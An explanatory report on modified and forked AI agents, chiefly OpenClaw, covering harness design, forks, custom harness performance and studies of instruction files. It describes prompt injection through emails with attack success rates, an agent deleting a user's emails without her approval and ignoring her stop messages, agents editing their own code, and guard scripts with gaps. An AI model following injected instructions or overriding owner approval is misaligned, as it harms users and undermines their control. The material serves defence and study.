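# Modified and forked AI agents: safety, security and upkeep

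## What an AI agent is made of and how users change it

An AI agent is a large language model plus the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. The model on its own takes in and produces text. The software, which engineers call the harness (some papers write "scaffold"), supplies instructions, stores information between conversations, carries out actions and limits what those actions can reach. Much of a harness is ordinary files on somebody's computer, so users and organisations can keep changing an agent long after its developer releases it.

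Most agents have the same six parts. The model produces the text, usually on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The control loop is the code that calls the model, runs the actions it selects, returns the results to it and controls when the agent stops or asks a person. Instruction files are text files that the agent loads as standing instructions. Persistent memory is information the agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. Tools are functions that let the agent act, for example by opening a file or running a command. Permissions determine which tools may run, on what data and with whose approval.

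OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It is a good example because anyone can inspect all of its parts except the model.

### OpenClaw's origin and present size

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw in November 2025 while playing with AI coding tools to organise his digital life, according to an AFP interview in Dawn, *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming*. In *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through the revision history of its front page. It was called Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, on 24 November 2025, then became CLAWDIS in December, Clawdbot in January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Many accounts give Clawdbot as the first name despite the two earlier ones,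 and reports from that winter may use different names for the same program.

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said he would move the project into a foundation (Help Net Security, *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*, 2026). By his own count after eight months, more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change, and almost 3,000 had code in the project (The AI Corner). Version 2.0 followed on 30 August 2026. According to Rudolph's *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026), written for the OpenClaw Foundation, the release had 933 contributors and included over 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), roughly half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted.

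These figures measure developers' work, not use. HK01's *OpenClaw 2.0上最大更新 AI Agent預設GPT 5.6及支援多人協作*, a Hong Kong news report on the 2.0 release, said that the project's popularity had faded and many users had left. Development has continued, however. The newest stable version in Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), which runs to 11 November 2026, is 2026.11.3, dated 10 November. On the same day, the project released 2026.9.37, an "extended-stable" version with the late-September code plus critical security updates, other fixes and some additions, such as support for new models.

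### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks the agent over Telegram to find out which iPad they bought for their father and tell their brother (one of Rudolph's examples). A long-running program called the Gateway receives the message. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Gateway converts messages from different apps into a common format, then matches each one to an agent and a conversation. Permissions already apply at this point. By default, a stranger who writes to the agent has to go through pairing, which the owner must approve, according to the front page of OpenClaw's code repository. Requests within one conversation then wait in a queue and run one at a time (OpenClaw, *Agent loop*).

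Next the harness assembles the context, which is all the text it will send to the model. The model has access to the user's history and the list of tools only if the harness includes them, which is why freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls this the most consequential engineering decision in such a system. OpenClaw draws on a folder called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating rules, SOUL.md the persona and its boundaries, USER.md the owner's preferences and IDENTITY.md the agent's name. MEMORY.md, the curated long-term memory, is meant only for the owner's private session, not for group chats. OpenClaw truncates text that exceeds its size limits, by default 20,000 characters for a file and 60,000 for the set, so a rule in the truncated part of a file does not reach the model by this route.

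The harness sends the package to the model's provider and gets back either a plain-text reply or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its parameters. For the iPad question, the first tool call would probably be a search of the mailbox for a receipt. The harness, not the model, runs the search, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The cycle repeats (open the receipt, send the brother a message) until the model returns a plain-text reply. Willison's installation in February 2026 had tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. In the owner's main session, these tools run directly on the host computer by default. They start in the workspace folder, but a command with a full file path can reach the rest of the machine unless the owner has turned on a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running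 tools.

The mailbox search also brings in text that neither the owner nor the developer wrote. This text enters the same context as the owner's rules, and the model can't reliably keep the two apart. Prompt injection is text from an outside source that the model wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a line in an email telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to a given address. HK01 relays figures from OpenClaw's documentation on 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios, in which the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. An attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so the rate of harmful actions alone may have been higher. The same documentation gives a persistent human attacker an over 80% chance of breaking the best available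 defences, and says that enforcement comes from tool policy, approvals and sandboxing.

After the brother gets his answer, the harness saves the record of the conversation, and the agent may also write to memory. Under OpenClaw's default instructions, the agent should put preferences into USER.md as directives, keep decisions and unfinished business in the memory files, and leave out secrets unless the owner explicitly asks it to include them. USER.md loads at the start of every session, so whatever the agent writes there acts as an instruction in later sessions.

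Much of what looks like a permission in this arrangement is only text. The rule against running destructive commands unless the owner asks is in the default instruction file, and the model may or may not follow it. The section of AGENTS.md about tools does not control which tools are available. In February 2026, an agent began deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, a user whose account Willison reproduces, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and the condensed version omitted her instruction. Her messages telling the agent to stop had no effect, and she had to run to the computer. An approval requirement in the harness itself should have survived compaction, which rewrites only the conversation.

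### Four ways of changing an agent

The shallowest way to change an agent is to edit its settings and text files. Anyone who can open the workspace can do this in a text editor or OpenClaw's browser interface, without programming. If Git, the standard program for recording successive versions of files, is installed, OpenClaw starts a Git record for each brand-new workspace, but a version is saved there only when somebody commits it. The main settings file, where the owner configures sandboxing, is outside the workspace, and OpenClaw's documentation warns against committing it to the workspace's record. An owner may therefore have a full history of AGENTS.md but no history of the settings that control what the agent can access.

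The developer can still update an agent whose files the owner has edited, because the program and the workspace are separate. OpenClaw's setup command recreates missing default files and leaves existing ones alone. This protects the owner's edits, but an edited file keeps its old wording when the developer improves the default. Updates can also break a customised installation. OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.1 report that updates now preserve more of a working setup and stop before a known problem can break a restart, which suggests that earlier updates were less reliable.

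Users can also install add-ons, which can bring in code as well as text. The smallest kind is a skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. A plugin is an installable package that may combine several such things. Any user can install a skill with one command. The page for *Agent Memory Architecture* on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, includes both that command and a warning that a security scan found sensitive or high-impact capabilities that the user should review. The skill sets up a five-file memory system that includes SOUL.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md, so it also affects the agent's instruction files.

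An add-on has a folder on the disk and usually a version number in a registry. OpenClaw's developers can keep updating the main program, but updates to the add-on come from whoever wrote it, and some authors have been malicious. When two skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the workspace instead of the one that came with the program. A user who copied a bundled skill into the workspace and adjusted it will therefore keep running that copy, and later corrections to the bundled version won't affect it.

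Forking changes the program itself. A fork is a copy of a program's code that somebody changes and maintains separately from the original project, which is called the upstream. OpenClaw's permissive MIT licence allows anyone to do this. Downloading and building the code takes a few commands, but changing it without breaking it takes programming skill, or a coding agent and the patience to check its work. Git keeps every committed change with its author and date, so a fork may be better documented than an installation whose owner has only edited text files.

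Upstream developers cannot send changes into someone else's fork, so the fork's maintainer has to merge them. Merging combines upstream's later changes with the fork's own. Git does this automatically when the two sides have changed different parts of the code, but a person has to decide what to keep if both have changed the same lines. Security fixes are the most important changes to merge, because after upstream publishes one, the fork stays vulnerable to attack until its maintainer merges the fix or writes an equivalent.

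The work of maintaining a fork depends on how fast upstream changes, and OpenClaw changes quickly. Rudolph counts 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, most of them a day or two apart. After a gap of nearly seven weeks, a single release included more than 16,000 pull requests. A maintainer who had forked the code in early July and wanted to stay current would have had to reconcile all those changes with their own. Version 2026.9.1 added another 1,186 pull requests.

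The agent can also edit its own files. It has tools for writing and editing, and its instructions and memory are in the folder where those tools work by default. In *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the research group Bau Lab describes its own installations, whose agents install the tools they need, fix bugs they run into and document what they learn. No person has to decide on a particular change. The owner may ask for it, but the agent may also make it while doing another task or because of an instruction injected through an email.

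When an agent changes itself, the depth of the change depends on what it edits. A new line in USER.md is a text edit, a new script in the skills folder is effectively an add-on, and an agent with access to its own source code can produce a fork that no person knows about. Updates succeed or fail just as they would if a person had made the same edit, but the record is less dependable. The conversation log should show the action, but Git records the result only after a commit, and in OpenClaw the timing of commits depends on the owner's instructions and the workspace's conventions.

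### Forks, packaged editions and reimplementations

Reports about OpenClaw use "fork", "variant" and "clone" for products that are related to the original code in quite different ways, and the relationship determines where a security fix has to come from. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 16,578 forks of OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. GitHub counts every copy that a user makes with its fork function, including copies made to propose one small change and copies that nobody touched again, so the number of forks that somebody maintains must be far smaller.

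Many of the best-known derivatives are packaged or hosted editions, in which a company makes OpenClaw easier to install or runs it for the customer. Wang and colleagues describe five from China. AutoClaw, from Zhipu AI, is a desktop application with one-click installation. Tencent's QClaw adds remote control of a computer through WeChat. Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, MiniMax's MaxClaw and Volcano Engine's ArkClaw run in the cloud. Such products can leave most of OpenClaw unchanged. In KimiClaw, a web page collects the request and a plugin passes it to an ordinary OpenClaw Gateway, which carries it out. The web page also blocks messages containing certain sensitive terms, such as the path of a system's password file, before they reach OpenClaw. The operator of a hosted edition chooses which version runs, so customers have to wait for the operator to provide a fix.

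Steinberger told AFP that he worried about the "cottage industry" of companies making OpenClaw simpler to install. He said he had deliberately left installation difficult so that people would stop and learn what prompt injection is. Easier installation was nevertheless one of the first aims of version 2.0.

A packaged edition can also be a fork if the company alters the code inside, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it has. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a Spanish journalist's look back after a year, lists Xiaomi's MiMo Claw and LG's ThinQ Claw as products built directly on OpenClaw. From that description, it is unclear whether the companies changed OpenClaw's code or only wrapped it.

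A reimplementation is a new program that does much the same job as the original with its own code. GoClaw's developers describe it as a port of OpenClaw to the programming language Go. ZeroClaw is written in Rust, and its developers report that it uses less than 5 megabytes of memory, against more than a gigabyte for OpenClaw, by their own measurements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, liked NanoClaw because one person can read through its core of about 4,000 lines and because it runs everything in containers by default. A fix to OpenClaw's TypeScript code cannot simply be merged into a Rust program. The Rust program may not have the flaw, or it may have it in another form because it copied the design that caused it. Its maintainers have to check.

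Some cases are hard to classify. CoderClaw's *Agent Loop* describes the same stages in the same order as OpenClaw's page of that title, with the same entry points and some nearly identical phrases under a different product name. The most likely explanation is that CoderClaw is a renamed fork, but a developer can copy documentation without copying the program. Settling the question would require comparing the two code histories.

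## Why people modify agents and what they gain

Most people who modify an agent want to decide something that a vendor would otherwise decide: where the agent keeps their data, which company's model it uses, how it fits their work, what its code contains or when faults get fixed. Some of the benefits follow directly from how the software works. Others are performance gains, and researchers have measured a few of these by running the same model in different harnesses. The measured gains from custom harnesses are smaller than those their builders report, especially on tasks for which nobody tuned the harness.

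### Local data and a choice of model

According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger describes OpenClaw as "local-first", meaning that users' personal data does not have to be stored in a company's cloud. The announcement of the OpenClaw name included the words "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." If the memory files are on the owner's disk, the owner can read them, delete them or give them to another agent.

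An agent that uses a hosted model such as Claude or GPT still sends the provider whatever it reads from memory or the mailbox. Only a model running on the owner's hardware avoids this. Local files also need protecting. Gavriel Cohen, who later founded NanoClaw, told Software Engineering Daily that OpenClaw had saved every message from all his WhatsApp groups in plain text on his computer, although he had added it to only one group. He discovered this by reading the logs, which he might never have seen if a company had hosted the agent.

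The design also lets users choose their model, provided somebody maintains the connections. LiteLLM, a company that makes software for connecting to many models, considered Anthropic's managed agents but built its own because it wanted to swap models and harnesses freely. The programmer Mario Zechner did the same work alone for his coding agent, Pi. Zechner (2025) explains in *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* that four programming interfaces cover almost every provider, but providers differ in which settings they accept and how they count usage. Pi can switch from Claude to GPT mid-conversation, though the record of the model's reasoning carries over only approximately. Zechner also found that existing harnesses usually worked badly with self-hosted models, mainly when the model called tools.

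Whether owners can freely choose a model also depends on who runs the project. According to a summary of a talk by Steinberger, in *State of the Claw*, independent governance and maintainers from several companies are meant to keep OpenClaw from depending on any one company. A fork gives its owner a further safeguard, because its existing code will keep working with other models even if upstream begins to favour one supplier.

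### Fitting the agent to one organisation's work

Companies that build their own agents usually cite what is unusual about their work. The payments company Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code, mostly in an uncommon variety of Ruby, with many in-house libraries unfamiliar to models. Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account by one of its engineers, gives the codebase as one reason for a custom agent, along with the company's regulatory obligations and the more than $1 trillion a year in payments the code handles.

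In late 2024 Stripe forked goose, an open-source coding agent from the company Block, and adapted it to work unattended. The model decides how to carry out the task, but ordinary code always performs certain steps, such as checking the code's style and submitting the changes. Each agent works on a disposable cloud machine that cannot reach customer data or production services, so Stripe lets it act without confirmation prompts. The agent gets a small selection from nearly 500 internal tools. Each week Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests that these agents wrote and people reviewed. This shows heavy use, but Stripe gives no comparison with an off-the-shelf agent on the same tasks, and its engineers still have Cursor and Claude Code for work they supervise.

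Ramp, a financial software company, built its agent, Inspect, on the open-source OpenCode. Its engineers can start work from Slack, a web page or a browser extension for editing visual components, and several people can watch and guide the agent together (InfoQ (2026)). In Port's *Inside the Software Factory*, Ramp's engineers argue that their own tool can be far more powerful than a bought one because "it only has to work on your code". As of May 2026, Inspect wrote about 75% of the company's merged pull requests. The equivalent of 5.5 people are in charge of it, and more than 150 engineers have contributed to its code. Most organisations couldn't spare that many people, and they can't judge from Inspect's high share of pull requests whether a commercial agent would have done as well.

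### Reading the code and cutting it down

Zechner built Pi partly because he wanted to see and control everything that went to the model. Its four tools read, write and edit files and run commands. Pi's instructions and tool descriptions together take up fewer than 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. He tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, and concluded that a minimal agent can do just as well as an elaborate one. The competing products ran with their own preferred models, so the comparison was not controlled.

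Later results suggest that he was largely right, at least for this benchmark. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a harness with a single tool for running commands. It solved 69.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 47.2% for OpenCode. An owner who strips an agent down may therefore lose little performance on similar tasks.

The claim that a small agent is safer has much weaker support. Cohen (2026), in *NanoClaw has no features (and that's a good thing)*, contrasts NanoClaw's small core with a 400,000-line agent in which all the code is open to attack, including code for features the owner doesn't use. This is plausible, because unused code can contain flaws and hardly anyone reads 400,000 lines before installing a program. But Cohen doesn't count the flaws in either kind of agent, and size is a poor guide to how much damage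 an agent can do. Pi, for example, is tiny but runs any command with the user's full privileges, without asking. Zechner thinks the permission checks in other agents mostly give only the appearance of security, and advises anyone uncomfortable with Pi's approach to run it in a container.

NanoClaw's protection comes mainly from containers and from keeping passwords out of the agent's reach. A large agent could have both. Cohen (2026), who develops NanoClaw, argues in *Don't trust AI agents* for an architecture that contains the damage when an agent misbehaves. Users add features by having Claude write code into their own copies. Each owner then has to check code that may differ from everyone else's, so a small program's advantage lasts only if the owner keeps reading the code.

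### The risks of staying with the vendor's version

Vendor updates change an agent even if its owner never modifies it. Zechner complained that Claude Code's instructions and tools changed with every release, which altered the model's behaviour and broke his workflow. By August 2025 he had published a tool for tracking these changes and a post on patching Claude Code. *Building pi in a World of Slop* (Zechner, 2026) also objects to reminders that a harness inserts into the conversation and tool results that it trims, both of which are hard for a user to notice. *The irrational effectiveness of the Pi harness* reports the same trouble with Claude Code and Codex. These accounts come from two people who prefer small agents, and neither measured how often a vendor's update made results better or worse.

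Users of closed code also have to wait for the vendor to fix faults. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source. Kilo, a competitor that argues for open code, collected reactions in *Claude Code Source Leak*. One developer said that caching bugs had been silently costing users 10 to 20 times more in tokens and would have been trivial to find in public code. A Reddit user then reported finding and patching the cause with Codex's help. These accounts make it plausible that users can sometimes fix a fault before the vendor does, but they are users' own reports, and nobody has shown that people who maintain their own agents get repairs sooner on average. Anthropic also had GitHub disable more than 8,100 repositories, which made it hard to maintain a patched version openly.

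An owner who modifies the harness still depends on the company that supplies the model. The leaked code included a check that requests came from a genuine copy of Claude Code. Cohen said Anthropic had blocked accounts from using their subscriptions for agents that polled for new messages every few minutes, which uses many tokens. An owner can escape this lock-in only by paying for access on other terms or by having another model that does the job well enough.

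### Changing the harness while the model stays the same

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites two early comparisons that found large gains from changing the harness. On the hard tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 6.7% with the general-purpose harness AutoGPT and 21.5% with one written for the benchmark. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source projects, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later, optimised one. Both models are now old, and current models do much better with only a command line.

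The same paper describes a comparison in which a model built a game from the same prompt under two harnesses. Working as a single agent, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9, while a fuller, multi-agent harness produced a working one in six hours for $200. The second attempt cost about 22 times as much, so the better result may have come as much from the extra spending as from the harness design.

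Lin and colleagues ran a more careful test with a newer model, GPT-5.4. They began with the one-tool harness and let an agent improve it. In each round, the agent read an analysis of the successes and failures, edited the harness and predicted which tasks each edit would fix or might break. The system then ran the tasks again and reversed edits that had not worked. The agent could not change the model, the reasoning budget or the program that scored the answers. After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

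Adding one part of the improved harness at a time to the original showed where the gain came from. Memory alone added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2. Middleware is code that runs between the model's actions, and here it forced a final check before the agent finished. The new system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the context, lowered the score by 2.3 points. Its 79 lines of advice relied on the other parts being present. The memory was also text, but it held 12 specific lessons about awkward cases, so concrete facts may be more useful than general advice.

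The parts' separate gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 that the whole harness gained, because several parts made the agent repeat similar checks. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so each task is worth 1.1 points, and Lin and colleagues ran the process once. The ranking of the parts could easily change in a second run. Evidence on whether instruction files help in general is mixed.

The improving agent predicted about half of the tasks its edits would fix, but only 11% of those they would break. Someone who edits a harness and tests only the problem they meant to solve would miss most of that damage.

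### Tuned harnesses on new tasks

The rise to 77.0% came on the same tasks that had guided the edits, so it may partly reflect a harness fitted to those tasks. Lin and colleagues checked this by running the finished harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. It solved 75.6%, against 75.2% for the original, a difference of about two bugs. It also used 12% fewer tokens, which saves money for a heavy user. On Terminal-Bench 2, the harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points. This suggests its benefit does not depend on GPT-5.4, but these were again the tasks used for tuning.

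In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same method more strictly. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who evaluated OpenClaw's security.) They tuned a harness on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, chose the best version on another 10 and scored it on 34 tasks used for neither step. The average success rate across three models was 63.2% both before and after tuning. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. They allowed half as many rounds as Lin and colleagues and switched off a component that searches other people's harnesses for ideas, so a longer or better-informed search might do better. They could also have missed a small gain because they scored only 34 tasks.

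They then tested whether trying again would have been a better use of the computing effort. Without access to the benchmark's tests, the original harness averaged 68.2%. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five attempts and chose the one it judged best, but fell to 67.4% after five rounds of harness tuning. With access to the tests, repeated attempts reached 82.0% and tuning 69.7%. In that case the tests also picked out the successful attempt. Few users have such tests, so the first comparison is closer to ordinary work. Five attempts take roughly five times as much computing on every new task, whereas tuning is done once, but this favours tuning only if the tuned harness does better on new tasks.

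The results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with a human baseline. Here the agent could rewrite its harness for each game as it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could revise only its memory and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The average gains were smaller in five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, at 13.3% for Opus 4.8 and 8.5% for GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to hard, unfamiliar tasks that give detailed feedback, while most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks need little more than a command line. Stripe's unusual code and millions of automated tests share some of these features, which makes its case for a custom agent more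 believable, though nobody has published a comparison to test it.

For most owners, the only reliable way to tell whether a change helped is to check the finished work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and found that improving one part of an agent often doesn't improve the final result. For example, better search through a company's files may make no difference if the agent doesn't use what it finds.

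Gains can also fade as models change. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives two reasons why money spent on a harness loses value quickly: new models can do more without help, and companies increasingly train them together with particular harnesses. Training them together favours the vendor's own version, though the small gap between Codex and a bare command line suggests the advantage is limited on Terminal-Bench.

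People who customise agents often make this problem worse by building a lasting fix whenever an agent makes a mistake, a practice that *EvoAgent* (2026) credits the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto with naming "harness engineering". In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) replayed five old mistakes from a personal collection of files, with and without their fixes, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it did not repeat the mistake even without the fix. The fourth mistake, an outdated count in the documentation, returned every time unless an automatic check blocked it. The test was small, but owners can easily do the same after changing models by removing each old fix, running the task that prompted it and keeping the fix only if the mistake comes back.

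## Changing an agent's written instructions

Many projects change their agents only by editing instruction files. Nearly all the research on these files concerns coding agents, because their AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files are in public repositories, along with their history. Only one of the studies below follows an agent that manages somebody's personal affairs. The results apply less directly to files such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, which describe a persona instead of a codebase.

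### How an instruction file reaches the model

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses put an instruction file's text into the context when a session starts and keep it there while the agent works. Most agents look for AGENTS.md, but the versions of Claude Code tested in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) look for CLAUDE.md and ignore AGENTS.md unless CLAUDE.md imports it. Claude Code also reads CLAUDE.md files in subfolders, but only when its work involves those folders. A rule in the wrong file may therefore never reach the agent, and the owner gets no warning.

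Once the text is in the context, it competes with everything else there, including the user's request and the code the agent has opened. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes two ways a clear rule can fail. The model may take no account of it, or it may prefer a pattern that is common in the surrounding code or a quicker way to finish the task. Sharma's example is the instruction file of Microsoft's editor VS Code, which forbids the command `npm run compile` because the project compiles itself continuously in the background. In many other projects that command is perfectly normal, so a model may well use it out of habit. (The example comes from trial conversations with a model, not from a recorded failure.)

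Sometimes the code contradicts the rule. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. They confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day the rule was written. One file banned a standard library from business code that used it in 107 places. Such rules often describe the design a team wants to reach, but few files mention this. The contradiction may do little harm in practice, since only 14 of 7,480 later commits that could have broken a rule did so.

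### Advice and enforcement

A written rule, such as OpenClaw's default rule against destructive commands, is only advice to the model, whereas a script in the harness can block the action. Sharma's ContextCov turns written rules into such scripts. It places a small program in front of commands such as `npm`. If the agent tries a forbidden command, the program blocks it and returns an error that quotes the rule and names the correct procedure. Other checks look for banned patterns in new code or for files in the wrong folder. For rules that need judgement, such as a ban on one component using another's stored data, ContextCov uses a model to judge compliance and only issues a warning.

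Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's personal harness combines written advice with rules enforced by code. The advice is in AGENTS.md and 11 skills. A guard script inspects every shell command and blocks destructive ones, and Git accepts a commit only after 17 automatic checks pass. Another script runs after each file edit in Claude Code and prints a reminder to update related documents. The model can ignore this reminder, so it is still advice even though code triggers it.

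In 74 logged sessions, the guard blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a remote project's history. It also blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and its pattern for `git reset --hard` missed versions with an extra option after `git`. A script enforces the exact pattern its author wrote, which may be wider or narrower than the rule the author intended.

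### How often agents follow written rules

McMillan measured this with a simple rule that the agent was unlikely to misunderstand. CLAUDE.md told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, no model added the comment to any of 1,669 functions. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the comment to about 60% to 68% of functions in the main tests.

The full experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions. McMillan varied the file's length, the rule's position in it, the number of instruction files and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these made a detectable difference. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one, and 63.7% without a contradiction and 64.1% with one. The results are evidence against an effect of length or contradiction, but they cannot exclude differences of less than about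 six percentage points for position or number of files.

The task mattered much more. Sonnet complied in 71.3% of functions when building a new dashboard and in 45.1% when reworking an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on, and the odds dropped by an average of 5.6% with each further function. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. This decline is a different problem from losing instructions when a harness shortens the context.

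The experiment tracked one harmless rule, so it cannot show whether an agent follows every rule in a 500-line file or how it handles a rule that gets in the way of the task.

Sharma tested a wider range of rules on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Agents complied with 67.0% of the constraints when given them only as text, and with 88.3% when ContextCov's executable checks were used. Their fixes worked about as well as before. Asking a model to review the work against the rules gave only 50.3% compliance, although every method had the same limit of five rounds of feedback. An exact error message seems much more useful to an agent than another model's opinion. The gain applies to rules specific enough to check. Sharma left out vague rules, which nobody can enforce reliably without asking the author what they meant.

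### Whether the files help agents finish their work

An agent can follow its instructions and still do no better at the task. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without instruction files and tested the results. They used SWE-bench Lite for files the agents had generated, and built a second set of 138 tasks from 12 smaller Python projects whose developers had written their own instruction files.

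Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points and raised costs by 20% on the first set, and lowered the success rate by 2 points and raised costs by 23% on the second. Developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 points and costs by about 19%, averaged over the four agents. The cost increase with generated files was statistically significant, but none of the changes in success rate were.

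The agents acted on the instruction files. They used the Python tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Overviews of the codebase, which agent vendors recommend, did not help the agents find the relevant files any sooner.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues got a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (2026). They had OpenAI's Codex repeat 124 small code changes from 10 repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output fell by 16.6%. They did not test whether the code was correct, and only looked through 50 of the results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

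Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Output is a small share of the tokens an agent uses, because the harness sends the growing context back to the model at every step. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median token total was 1.3% higher with the file, but the average was 9.9% lower because a few of the largest runs used fewer tokens. An agent can therefore finish sooner and write less while using about the same number of tokens overall.

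The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues accepted only changes of up to 100 lines, and only AGENTS.md files that described the project, its structure and its conventions. These differences may not explain everything. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task with developers' files, though with wide margins of error. Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points to how the text reaches the agent as another possible cause. It compared loading the full file with giving the agent a hint about where to look things up, a factor Lulla and colleagues did not control. Jarmak lists Khatri's results with those of Gloaguen and colleagues as null or conflicting evidence.

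The file's content probably matters more than its presence. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which randomly chosen rules worked about as well as rules people had selected, and only explicit prohibitions improved performance on their own. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) criticises earlier work on token use for treating AGENTS.md as a single unit, and tests each category of instruction separately. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to requirements the agent can't find elsewhere in the project.

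That advice suits the popular Python tools they tested, which the models' training already covered. A file may help more at a company with unusual code, such as Stripe. Tests of whether a program works also don't measure whether the agent's code follows the project's conventions, which is one of the main reasons for having the file.

### When two instruction files disagree

Teams that use several agents often keep several instruction files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,387 files from 1,000 GitHub repositories. Among the more popular repositories with any instruction file, 42.2% had files in more than one format.

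One example is Dawarich, an open-source program that records where its user has been. Its AGENTS.md tells agents to check the formatting of JavaScript code with a program called Prettier. Its CLAUDE.md requires a different program, Biome, with an option that rewrites the code. A developer using Codex and another using Claude Code would therefore apply different formatters to the same files. Wherever the two programs disagree about layout, each agent could undo the other's formatting while following its own instructions, and reviewers would have to read through changes that don't affect how the code runs.

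Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same subject from different files in one repository. In 62 pairs, or 16.1%, the guidance diverged, so an agent would act differently depending on which section it followed. They found no outright contradictions, and some differences may be deliberate, since half of all the pairs covered different folders or components, where different instructions can make sense.

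AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the same repository usually cover almost the same topics, but fewer than a third of their headings match, so a developer who changes "Running tests" in one file may not notice that "Test commands" in the other needs the same change. The simplest fix is to keep the rules in one file and have the other import it or point to it.

Shanto and colleagues also found that 40.4% of the 448 files with edit records had only one recorded modification. These files may still have been up to date, since a short file of lasting rules may need no changes and the records cover only some pull requests. But dos Santos and colleagues found that 24 of 100 popular projects had never changed their instruction file after its first commit, though all 24 had kept changing their other files.

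### Why the files keep growing

When developers revise an instruction file, they mostly add to it. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, and 78% reported changing rules to correct the AI's mistakes, typically by adding a new prohibition. In the paper's analysis of 1,540 rule changes in public projects, however, the main reasons were expanding the context (29%) and enriching existing rules (27%). The results may differ because developers remember irritating failures best, or because they leave those failures out of their commit messages.

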